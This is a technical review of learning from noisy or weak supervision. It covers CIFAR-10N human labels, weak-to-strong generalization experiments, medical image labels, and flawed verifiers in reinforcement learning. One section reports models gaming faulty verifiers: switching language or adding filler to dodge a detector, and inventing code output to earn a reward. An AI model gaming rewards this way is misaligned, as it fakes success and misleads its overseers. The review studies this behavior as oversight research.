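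One experiment compared two sets of features for estimating flip probabilities on CIFAR-10 photographs with instance-dependent noise. With 40% of labels wrong, the average error in the estimated probabilities was 8.4 percentage points using features from a network trained on slightly noisy labels, and 2.5 points using features from a method designed to separate independent factors.

A third approach treats the flip rates at each input as a weighted mixture of a few basic patterns. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues describe, the patterns belong to parts of the input. *MIND* (Ren, 2026) applies the idea to labels from pretrained models, where one pattern might cover the edges of objects and another thin structures. Ren assumes that each pattern is the only one present in some region of the network's feature space, and that the correct label dominates there. Under these assumptions, by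 Ren's theorem, the patterns and their weights are identifiable.

As stated, these conditions are not sufficient. With a single pattern, they reduce to ordinary class-conditional noise. The clinic described earlier, whose noisy probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, satisfies them whether its diagnoses are all correct or have flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1. Anchor points within each region would rule out one of these explanations.

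Causal models include assumptions about what produces the label and what produces the error. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each input into a noise-resistant part, which causes the clean label, and a noise-sensitive part, which contributes to mistakes. It proves that the flip rates are identifiable if the learner can recover the noise-sensitive part. Lin, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning the Latent Causal Structure for Modeling Label Noise*, allow the hidden causes to influence one another and learn these relations from noisy data. In the example of the supervisor who overlooks "not", the noise-sensitive part is the presence of that word. A learner that singled out this word would still need some reason to conclude that the labels on inputs containing it are wrong.

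### Clean labels

Clean labels can identify the true labelling, and the number needed depends on how many inputs each one determines the label of. In the simplest case, the inputs fall into known regions, and all inputs in a region share a clean label. One clean label per region is then enough, however many inputs the region contains. If the noisy labels give no reliable information about the clean ones, the learner needs a clean label from every region whose label other facts don't determine.

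The six-type example has six regions, but four clean labels are enough to identify the true labelling. Exactly one of types 1 to 3 is negative and exactly one of types 4 to 6 is positive, so clean labels for two types in each set of three determine the third.

The regions can be larger if the supervisor is either always right or always wrong within each one, even if the true label varies there. For example, suppose we know that this holds for statements containing "not" and for statements without it. Two clean labels, one from each group, are then enough to correct the whole dataset.

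Several complications raise the cost:

- **Ambiguous inputs.** If the clean labels in a region are split 60% to 40%, it takes about 100 of them to put the majority two standard errors from a tie.
- **Random checks.** With 1,000 equally common regions, someone who draws inputs at random needs about 7,500 clean labels on average to reach every region.
- **Unknown boundaries.** A supervisor may be wrong on 5% of a region that looks uniform. It takes about 60 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding even one of these errors.

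The last problem also affects methods that learn flip rates from a clean sample and apply them elsewhere. *InstanT* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network on inputs with clean labels to predict the flip rates at other inputs. It cites the three-label theorem to argue that more than three clean examples per class make these rates identifiable. But the theorem is about three noisy labels of one input, and examples from the same class are different inputs, so the argument also needs an assumption about how flip rates at one input relate to those at another.

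*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a more cautious approach to models that judge the work of AI agents, which is to correct a judge's errors only where the clean sample covers the cases in question, and otherwise to report a range of possible results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to check each pairing of judge and model separately. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so its error rate depends on which model's answers it judges.

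Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share and to choose how to combine their votes. Such a set can reveal these mistakes, or help to choose among supervisors, without covering every region. Correcting every label takes more checking. A few checks may be enough if a supervisor's mistakes follow a few recognisable features, but if they follow no pattern and the majority label is unreliable, each question needs its own check.

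## Human annotators of ten-class photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid people to relabel the 50,000 training images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has a clean label and several human labels for every image, so researchers can measure where people make mistakes and how much those mistakes harm a learner.

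Wei and colleagues recruited 747 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task consisted of ten images, paid three cents plus a possible bonus, and had a two-minute limit. Three different workers labelled every image. Wei and colleagues did not check the answers against the clean labels, and rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. They then built five sets of labels:

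| Version | Label used for each image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The majority label, or a random one of the three if all differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third label submitted | 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong label if any of the three is wrong | 40.21% |

The Worst version exaggerates human error because it is built by using the clean labels to pick out workers' mistakes. If workers label an image correctly with probability 0.75, its Worst label is correct with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42. If the workers who mislabel that image all choose the same wrong class, that class becomes the most common label in the Worst version, even though the correct class is the most common among the original labels.

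The published rates also show that workers made the same mistake more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images. They were all correct on 59.79% of all images, which are those whose Worst label is correct. The remaining 0.48%, about 240 images, received the same wrong label three times. If workers made independent mistakes on 17.7% of labels and chose evenly among the nine wrong classes, this would happen to only about three images.

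### Testing whether errors depend on the image

Some of this agreement comes from classes that look alike. Workers confused trucks and automobiles especially often, at a rate of roughly 25% to 30%. That alone would be class-conditional noise if every truck were equally likely to be called an automobile. Three labels are too few to estimate the flip rates of a single image, so Wei and colleagues tested this assumption on groups of similar images:

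1. They trained a network on the clean labels and used its internal representation of the images to divide each class into five clusters.
2. For each cluster, they calculated how often workers chose each of the ten labels. Under class-conditional noise, these frequencies would be the same in all five clusters of a class, apart from chance.
3. They made synthetic labels by flipping the clean ones at random, using the workers' average flip rates for each class, and calculated the same frequencies.
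4. They measured the distance between the human and synthetic frequencies, and compared it with the distance between two sets of synthetic frequencies, which shows how much difference to expect from chance.

They repeated this ten times with slightly altered images. The human labels differed from the synthetic ones by far more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). When they tested each class separately, the difference was significant at the 5% level for every class except automobiles. In CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes, it was significant for about half.

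The very small p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the ten repetitions reuse the same human labels and so are not independent. The test also shows only that flip rates vary within a class, not by how much. But the conclusion is plausible, and the comparison with synthetic labels in training supports it.

Some of the variation comes from the workers. Wei and colleagues collected the labels in ten batches, and the error rate of the Worst labels ranged from 30% to 59% across batches. Since the images were assigned to batches at random, this difference must come mainly from the workers. Such carelessness is unrelated to what a photograph shows, so a learner can average it out.

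### Human errors compared with random flips

Wei and colleagues measured the effect on learning by training a ResNet-34 separately on human labels and on synthetic class-conditional labels with matching flip rates. With clean labels, ordinary training reached 92.9% accuracy on the test images. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with noisy labels.

| Training method | Labels | Synthetic flips | Human errors |
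|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Aggregate | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| Ordinary training | Random 1 | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | Worst | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | Worst | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Early-learning regularization | Worst | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| DivideMix | Worst | 93.6% | 92.6% |

Human errors harmed ordinary training more than random flips did, and the gap grew to nine points on the Worst labels. Forward correction, which adjusts the network's predictions using one set of flip rates per class, left a gap of seven points. The gap almost disappeared with DivideMix, which replaces labels that appear wrong with the network's predictions. Early-learning regularization, which keeps a network's predictions close to those it made early in training, did slightly better on the human labels than on the random flips.

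Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation. Networks usually learn the correct labels first and later fit the wrong ones. People tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, so their mistakes follow visual patterns that a network can learn. During training, Wei and colleagues' network became confident in wrong predictions more readily with human labels than with synthetic ones.

DivideMix recovered nearly all the lost accuracy when trained on the same Worst labels. Much of the loss therefore came from how the ordinary network learned, and it does not show that the human labels lack the information needed to find the true classes.

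### How much of the truth survives

Zhu and colleagues found that an even simpler method does better if the learner starts with good features. As in their tests of symmetric noise, they fitted a linear classifier to DINOv2 features. They did not try to correct or remove wrong labels, and they chose the classifier's settings by cross-validation on the noisy data.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy on clean test labels |
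|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 99.25% |
| Human, Aggregate | 9% | 98.69% |
| Human, Random 1 | 17% | 98.80% |
| Human, Worst | 40% | 95.71% |
| Symmetric flips | 40% | 99.10% |
| Synthetic instance-dependent flips | 40% | 93.35% |
| Synthetic instance-dependent flips | 50% | 74.67% |

At the same error rate of about 40%, symmetric flips barely lowered accuracy, human errors lowered it by 3.5 points, and one type of synthetic instance-dependent noise lowered it by 5.9. The Aggregate labels contain half as many errors as the Random 1 labels, but training on them gave no better result. Majority voting mostly removes scattered mistakes, which the classifier would have averaged out anyway, and leaves more of the mistakes that workers share.

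On the Worst labels, a more elaborate method called ProMix beat the simple classifier's 95.71% with 96.34%, and Zhu and colleagues themselves reached 96.66% by using a different loss with the same features. The simple classifier outperformed ProMix on all the other versions of CIFAR-10N.

The learner needed good features and also had to be unable to memorise individual mistakes. A linear classifier on features from a smaller version of DINOv2 reached 91.1% accuracy with the Worst labels. When Zhu and colleagues let training adjust the whole network, accuracy fell to 67.4%. With clean labels, the same adjustment raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%.

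Zhu and colleagues also estimated the share of images for which the most probable Worst label is wrong. The relative signal strength is zero on these images. They trained two linear classifiers on DINOv2 features, one with the clean labels and one with the Worst labels, and used their predicted probabilities on the test images as estimates of the clean and noisy class probabilities. They concluded that the most probable noisy class differs from the most probable clean class on at most about 4% of images, although 40% of the Worst labels are wrong.

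They call this a conjecture, and the method can't establish more than that, because the true class probabilities are unknown and a classifier's predictions may be poor estimates of them. If workers usually mislabel a small group of images, a linear classifier can miss that pattern and predict the correct class for those images. The 4% would then be too low. Errors in fitting the noisy labels could also make it too high.

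The estimate is also not independent of the accuracy figures. The classifier trained on Worst labels is wrong on 4.29% of test images, and the one trained on clean labels is wrong on 0.75%. Their predictions must differ on between 3.54% and 5.04% of the images, so an estimate near 4% was almost inevitable.

Many labels per image would allow a more direct check. CIFAR-10H, an earlier dataset, has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. But it excludes workers who did badly on easy images, and only about 5% of its labels are wrong, so it can't show how often the Worst labels mislead.

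Even with these reservations, CIFAR-10N shows that errors can depend strongly on the input and still leave the true labelling almost fully recoverable, as long as the correct class remains the most common label. In CIFAR-100N, the most common human label is wrong for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars. The overall error rate of 40.2% is almost exactly that of CIFAR-10N's Worst labels, but the linear classifier loses nearly three times as much accuracy, falling from 92.9% to 83.2%. Some of these "errors" are debatable, though, such as when a photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the clean label "flatfish" but many workers would reasonably choose "man".

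### Later relabelling studies

The more recent *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) also found that people can get whole classes wrong. Volunteers and other labellers graded camera images by visibility. Images with the reference label "cloudy" received 59% of their votes for "obscured" and 21% for "cloudy". A learner trained on these votes would usually give the wrong answer for that class, however many votes it had. But the reference labels were unreliable. When the person who had made them relabelled 232 images three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed.

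Reference labels can also be wrong in better-known datasets, especially for difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs, have wrong labels. Part of the evidence came from one annotator, who missed 29% of the wrong labels in a test with known answers. Correcting for these misses with the backward calculation used for class-conditional noise raises the estimate to 44%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a careful relabelling of ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Annotators then reviewed images for which GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels, and in about half of the single-label cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

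Language models used as annotators also tend to confuse similar answers. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares a model's labels with those of an independent labeller. The two disagreed on 33 multiple-choice questions, and in 18 cases (55%) the independent labeller chose the option most easily confused with the model's answer. Choosing uniformly at random among the wrong options would have produced 27%. The sample is small, but the paper estimates that a 3.5% rate of such errors would lower accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for symmetric errors.

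Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* that annotators check only the images on which several models disagree. This saves work but misses any mistake that all the models share.

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) blurred or otherwise damaged photographs and had a pool of classifiers label them. Some kinds of damage produced label distributions closer to those in CIFAR-10H than an existing synthetic benchmark did. DivideMix, which worked well on CIFAR-10N, failed on some of the new datasets, even though it had worked at similar error rates when the errors came from unreliable classifiers. Its success with one group of human annotators may therefore not extend to other patterns of error.

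The true classes in CIFAR-10N can remain recoverable even after a network has memorised the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, 2026) trained an image model until it reproduced 99% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N's Worst set. They then calculated which of the model's parameters each image and its label would change in further training, and compared this pattern with the average for each class. The method found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. But it calculates the class averages from the noisy labels. If a yes-or-no supervisor were 51% accurate, both averages would be almost even mixtures of the two true classes, and the comparison would barely distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

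### Why near-chance labels are different

The favourable result for CIFAR-10N depends on two advantages that a near-chance supervisor lacks.

A single worker chose the correct label about 82% of the time, and even the Worst labels are correct 60% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. An image therefore has to be much harder than average before workers choose a wrong class more often than the right one. By contrast, if a supervisor is only 51% accurate on yes-or-no questions, a flip rate one percentage point above average makes the two answers equally common.

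Suppose there are only two possible answers, and flip rates vary between inputs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The more likely label for an input is wrong when its flip rate exceeds one half. With an average flip rate of 18%, about the same as the workers', this happens on less than 0.1% of inputs. With an average of 49%, it happens on about 46% of them.

Second, the annotators could spread their errors over nine wrong classes. Suppose workers label a blurred photograph of a cat "cat" 45% of the time, "dog" 30%, "deer" 15% and "frog" 10%. Most of the labels are wrong, but "cat" is still the most common. If the same workers were asked only whether the photograph shows a cat, and answered consistently with those labels, 55% would say no and the majority would be wrong. The workers' preference for a few similar classes reduces the benefit of having many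 wrong classes, but a yes-or-no question removes it, because every error supports the same wrong answer.

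## Weak-model errors compared with random flips at equal accuracy

In theory, a perfectly flexible student with unlimited labels from a weak model would copy all its mistakes, but the students Burns and colleagues trained did better. On 22 language benchmarks, students from the GPT-4 family recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when their supervisors were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The students recovered only about 10% on the data OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which reply a person will prefer.

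Burns and colleagues ran three smaller experiments to find out what these gains depend on. In each, they kept the supervisor's accuracy the same and varied how easily the student could reproduce its errors.

### Errors that a linear student can copy exactly

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a set of science exam questions turned into yes-or-no form. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family converted each question into a list of numbers, or features. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k features. Its student was also a linear classifier but used more of the features, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra ones a weight of zero.

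Burns and colleagues trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labelled questions, and the supervisors then labelled the other 13,000 for the students. The table compares these labels with two alternatives.

| Labels the student learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers | Hardly more accurate than the supervisor |
| Correct labels, randomly flipped to the same accuracy | Much more accurate than the labels |
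| Answers of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | About as accurate as that supervisor without the flips |

Counting disagreements explains all three results. A student choosing from a fixed set of classifiers ends up near the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the true labelling disagrees with 30% of them. When the errors are random, no other classifier can disagree with much less than 30% without memorising individual questions, so the student ends up near the true labelling. When the errors come from a supervisor that the student can imitate, the supervisor's labelling disagrees with none of the labels, so the student chooses that instead.

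The same count works when random flips are added to the supervisor's own errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of questions and someone then flips 20% of its answers at random. The resulting labels are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. They disagree with the supervisor's original answers on 20% of questions and with the true labelling on 32%, so the student learns to imitate the supervisor and reaches 80% accuracy.

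This student is 12 points more accurate than its labels, although it has learned nothing that the supervisor hadn't learned. If the ceiling were 90%, its PGR, with the labels' accuracy as the baseline, would be 12/22, or 55%. A student can therefore get a high PGR just by averaging out the random part of the errors in its labels.

Burns and colleagues also added random noise to the labels of real weak models. The students then copied the labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. This is expected, because symmetric noise doesn't change which classifier disagrees with the fewest labels.

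Students in the SciQ experiment agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, but not always. Burns and colleagues attribute this imperfect imitation to the limited number of examples and a mild penalty on large weights. The experiment covers only one dataset and one simple kind of student, but every student used features from the same pretrained model, so differences in pretraining cannot explain why the three sets of labels had such different effects.

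### Six error patterns at one error rate

The next experiment compared six sets of labels with the same error rate on each of several language tasks. One set came from a weak model. For the other five, Burns and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong, choosing

- random questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least sure
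- the questions that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

A perfectly flexible student with unlimited data would have a PGR of 1 with the random flips and 0 with each of the other patterns. Real students learned from limited data, and their PGR varied widely between the patterns.

Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the correct labels without learning the errors. When the labels came from a weak model, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned its mistakes. They started to copy errors much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions, presumably because length is an easy pattern to learn.

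The two patterns based on the ceiling model's confidence resemble the noise that Oyen and colleagues placed near the decision boundary and far from it. Where the errors fall could strongly affect the student's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and the ceiling model is 90% accurate overall, but only 60% accurate on the fifth of questions where it is least sure. If the supervisor mislabels all of those questions, a student with the ceiling model's abilities learns to give the opposite answers there and is right 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 86%, only four points below the ceiling model's, which gives a PGR of 0.6. If the errors instead fall on a fifth of questions that the ceiling model always gets right, a student that learns to reverse its answers there loses 20 points and ends at 70%, a PGR of −1.

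Burns and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy in their main experiments. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-model data often started to drop well before it had seen every example once, so the drop wasn't just due to memorising individual labels. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy was highest gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so this comparison measures the damage but isn't a practical remedy.

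Later theoretical work supports this account. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) simulated a small student network learning from a weak one. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fitted every label and was about as accurate as its supervisor, but with 2,000 it was more accurate. In another run, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly perfect, then fell as training continued. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student too long, and says the supervisor's confidence should be well calibrated. For tasks with numerical answers, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's error in fitting the weak labels.

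Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less often on questions the supervisor got wrong, although they might be expected to copy more errors because they can represent more complicated patterns. The effect on overall agreement can be small. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors on 90% to 87% of questions across the range of model sizes.

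### When the prompt contains the weak label

Future models may be much better at imitating their human supervisors than these students were at imitating weak models. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the weak model's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", and then asking for the student's own answer.

They trained students with and without a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers even when they contradict the weak labels. The table gives the average PGR.

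| Training method | Original questions | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average of 0.046 has a reported spread of ±0.108, so the average is not clearly above zero.

This experiment is especially informative about identifiability because it kept the labels fixed and changed only how hard the weak model was to copy. If the weak model always answers a question the same way, the question already determines what the added sentence says, so the noisy-optimal classifier is the weak model with or without that sentence. Since the labels alone did not favour the truth, the gains on the original questions must have come from the difficulty of copying the weak model combined with what the student already knew.

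The experiment also suggests that whether errors are random depends on what the student can see. Suppose someone flips 30% of the correct labels at random and writes each resulting label into its prompt. A student that reads the prompt can predict every label exactly, so for that student the errors are no longer random. It can copy the labels and be right 70% of the time, whereas a student that sees only the questions could learn the true labelling from the same labels.

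### Labels for medical images

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared model errors with random flips on three sets of medical images. The supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The students were smaller image classifiers, which also learned from 10 to 1,000 correct expert labels for the tissue and skin images, and 50 to 1,000 for the chest X-rays. The table shows the range of results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Where there were several classes, the AUC is averaged over them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

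| Images and task | Weak labels | AUC with model's labels | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer or not | 50,000 | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 5,000 | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 possible labels | 5,000 | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

The model's errors did more harm than random flips on the tissue and skin images, but less on the X-rays. Xu and colleagues argue that which does more harm depends on how the model's answers relate to the task. On a yes-or-no task, random errors cancel out in a large sample while the model's errors remain. On a task with many rare findings, random flips create so many false positives that the model's coarse but consistent answers are more useful than randomly flipped labels.

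The tissue experiment is the strongest of the three. The two classes were equally common, and 27.2% of the labels were wrong whether they came from BiomedCLIP or from random flips. A student trained on 1,000 correct labels alone reached an AUC of 0.936. Adding 50,000 randomly flipped labels raised this to 0.958, while adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP lowered it to 0.854. BiomedCLIP's own AUC was 0.84, so the students that learned from its labels did little more than copy it. Larger students didn't solve the problem. When correct labels were scarce, the best results of six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters all lay between 0.841 and 0.865.

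The skin comparison is much weaker, because the two sets of labels differed in more than the pattern of their errors. Xu and colleagues flipped 20.5% of the correct labels at random, but they report that BiomedCLIP misclassified 35.3% of cases when labelling lesions as malignant or benign. Its labels also distinguished only those two categories, whereas the flipped labels distinguished all eight diagnoses. The student models trained on BiomedCLIP's labels may have done worse simply because those labels were less accurate and less detailed.

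BiomedCLIP classified each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and Xu and colleagues used this answer for all 15 labels. Most individual findings are rare. If 5% of 5,000 patients have a finding, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 180 true positives among more than 1,500 positive labels. BiomedCLIP's answer is also a poor label for a particular finding, but it is right more often for patients who have the finding than for those who don't. The results for individual findings fit this explanation. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the AUC was 0.799 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 with random flips.

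But this is an advantage for small samples only. Symmetric noise doesn't change which patients are more likely to have a finding, so with enough randomly flipped labels the student would still learn the correct ranking. The number of flipped labels needed to match one correct label, when estimating how common a finding is among similar images, is

η̃(1 − η̃) / [(1 − 2ρ)² η(1 − η)].

With η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.283, this is about 24, so 5,000 flipped labels are about as useful as 210 correct ones. The experiment gives a similar figure. A student trained on 5,000 flipped labels and 50 correct ones reached an AUC of 0.588, against 0.591 for a student trained on 250 correct labels alone.

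By the same estimate, 50,000 flipped labels would be as useful as about 2,100 correct ones. Just 1,000 correct labels gave an AUC of 0.673, whereas students with 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels and up to 250 correct ones stayed near 0.625. Random flips would therefore probably have given a higher AUC than BiomedCLIP's labels if Xu and colleagues had used ten times as many labels.

The X-ray comparison doesn't match accuracy for individual findings either. BiomedCLIP was wrong 28.3% of the time about whether an image was abnormal. If it called about half the images abnormal, and its answer served as the yes-or-no label for every finding, nearly half of the labels for a rare finding would be wrong. For the label "No Finding", its answers were reversed, because "abnormal" counted as a positive label. The AUC for that label was 0.284, worse than guessing. Random flips at a rate below 50% cannot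 reverse a ranking like this.

Losses designed for random noise helped little with these systematic errors. Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy, which combines ordinary cross-entropy with the more robust mean absolute error, and saw no improvement. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on the skin images, the same loss slightly lowered the AUC when the student had 10 to 50 correct labels. With 1,000 correct labels, it raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.731, but training on those labels alone gave 0.854.

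### Random and systematic errors in rewards

The most controlled recent comparisons using language models come from reinforcement learning, where an automatic verifier replaces the supervisor. Equal accuracy is harder to maintain here because the model writes the answers the verifier checks. As the model learns, it may produce more of the answers the verifier gets wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on decimal arithmetic and gave the verifier different kinds of errors. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy, although Gupta and Joshi note that one model ended lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic errors had very different effects:

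- **Rejecting every answer in English.** At first the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers, but both models found a way round this and then learned the task. One switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that confused the program that detected the language.
- **Accepting answers close to the correct one.** After about 50 training steps, nearly every answer earned a reward, so the models had little reason to improve further.
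- **Accepting any answer that contained a certain word.** With "Certainly", the model usually still did the arithmetic correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", the word behind the 0.6% accuracy described earlier, it learned to write code and invent the output.

Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted close answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the correct value. It then made fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, so error rate cannot explain the difference. The extra harm probably came from rewarding consistent overestimates or underestimates.

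Using a correct verifier on one training step in ten mostly restored normal learning when the errors had only made the model's accuracy level off. When the errors caused a collapse, correct feedback on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but using it on half the steps prevented it.

Errors in real verifiers can be just as regular. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested programs that check mathematical answers and found that most of their errors came from trivial features such as a final full stop or a line break. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on 49.9% of the answers.

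*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that random errors are less harmful. It replaced the correct answers to mathematical problems with wrong ones. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary, random answers made performance collapse, while wrong answers from a language model only reduced the gains from training.

This comparison differs from one using random flips at 70% accuracy. Random errors are harmless only while the correct answer remains the most common label, and here every reference answer was supposed to be wrong. A random number is also unlikely to match anything the model writes, so it would rarely lead to a reward. The language model's mistakes were plausible answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. The two sets of answers therefore probably differed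 in accuracy as well as error pattern.

### What the student already knew

Comparisons at equal accuracy show that label accuracy alone doesn't determine what a student learns. They don't directly test whether the labels determine the true labelling, because a pretrained student also has information from pretraining.

Suppose a student's pretraining has given it three simple ways to divide a set of statements: true or false, formal or informal, and cheerful or gloomy. The labels from a supervisor who overlooks the word "not" match the first division on 70% of the statements. If the other two divisions are unrelated to the truth, the labels match each of them on about half. The student chooses the first division because it fits the labels best, and gets every statement right even though the supervisor's errors are entirely systematic. If "true or false, ignoring the word 'not'" is a fourth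 simple option, the student chooses that instead because it fits all the labels.

In this example, pretraining provides the assumption needed for identifiability by ruling out most of the labellings that would fit the data. The labels only have to favour the truth over the few that remain. If the supervisor's own labelling is among those few, the student can fit the labels better by copying the supervisor, as happened with the linear students on SciQ and the students that could read the weak label in the prompt.

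It is hard to measure how much a language model student already knows. Burns and colleagues note that their students had read a lot of human writing during pretraining, which may have made the correct answers unusually easy to draw out. With correct labels, their largest models did about as well on many tasks after seeing five examples in the prompt as after full training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines students' gains from weak supervisors in terms of complementary knowledge, which could explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 75% by learning from a supervisor that is 70% accurate.

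An image experiment by Burns and colleagues avoids part of this problem. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. The students were linear classifiers trained on features from DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. The student using the larger DINO model reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, giving a PGR of 41.5%. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor even if its pretraining included no labelled examples, as long as its features make the true classes easy to separate.

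Most of the students tested on tissue images had been pretrained on everyday photographs, and with BiomedCLIP's labels they hardly improved on their supervisor. The less relevant pretraining may be the reason, but other differences, such as the training method, could also explain the result. A direct test would give the same weak labels to students with different pretraining but equal ability to copy the supervisor.

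A student's failure also doesn't prove that the true labels could not be recovered. On the original language tasks, the confidence loss raised the average PGR from about 0.2 to about 0.8 with the same weak labels and pretrained students, so the ordinary students had failed to use information that was already available.

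## Which noise model fits a near-chance supervisor

A supervisor that gets 51% of balanced yes-or-no questions right could fit any of the three noise models, and its student could end up perfectly accurate or no better than a coin toss. The table compares five such supervisors on questions with definite answers. The last column gives the accuracy of the noisy-optimal classifier, which a flexible student reaches with unlimited labels.

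| Supervisor | How it answers | Flip rates | Noisy-optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errs by chance on 49% of its answers | 0.49 everywhere | 100% |
| Naysayer | Says "no" 98% of the time | 0.97 for true statements, 0.01 for false ones | 50% (100% with the right cut-off) |
| Guesser | Knows 2% of the answers and guesses the rest | 0 on 2% of questions, 0.5 on the others | 51% |
| Rule follower | Applies a fixed rule that is right on 51% of questions | 0 on 51% of questions, 1 on the others | 51% |
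| Half-reliable | Is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 22% on the other half | 0.20 on one half, 0.78 on the other | 50% |

The naysayer labels 3% of true statements and 1% of false ones as true, so the right cut-off is 0.02. The guesser's labels are evenly split on 98% of the questions, so its student can only guess there too. The half-reliable supervisor's student learns the right answers on one half of the questions and the wrong answers on the other. Anyone who could tell the halves apart could reverse the labels in the unreliable half, and the student would then get everything right.

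The random supervisor, the naysayer and the guesser all fit the noise model in *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2021). In this model, each input has some probability of being "confusing". The supervisor labels an input correctly if it isn't confusing, and otherwise picks a label without regard to the truth. Every question has a 98% chance of confusing the random supervisor, which then says "yes" half the time. The naysayer is confused with the same probability, but then says "yes" only about 1% of the time. The guesser is never confused by 2% of the questions and always confused by the rest. All three know 2% of the answers on average. A student can learn everything if this knowledge is spread evenly over all the questions, as it is for the first two, but almost nothing if it is concentrated on a few, as it is for the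 guesser.

### How little a harmless near-chance supervisor can know

Suppose that no flip rate exceeds one half, so that an ordinary student with enough data converges to the truth. Let f(x) be the flip rate that applies at x, and let the supervisor's accuracy be 1/2 + γ. The margin 1/2 − f(x) is then never negative, and its average over all inputs is γ. If a share s of the inputs had a margin of at least t, those inputs alone would contribute at least st to the average. Therefore st ≤ γ, or

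s ≤ γ/t.

For a 51% supervisor, γ is 0.01. At most 20% of questions can have a flip rate of 45% or less, at most 10% a flip rate of 40% or less, and at most 2% a flip rate of zero. The guesser reaches the 2% limit. A near-chance supervisor whose majority answers are all correct must therefore be close to guessing on almost every question.

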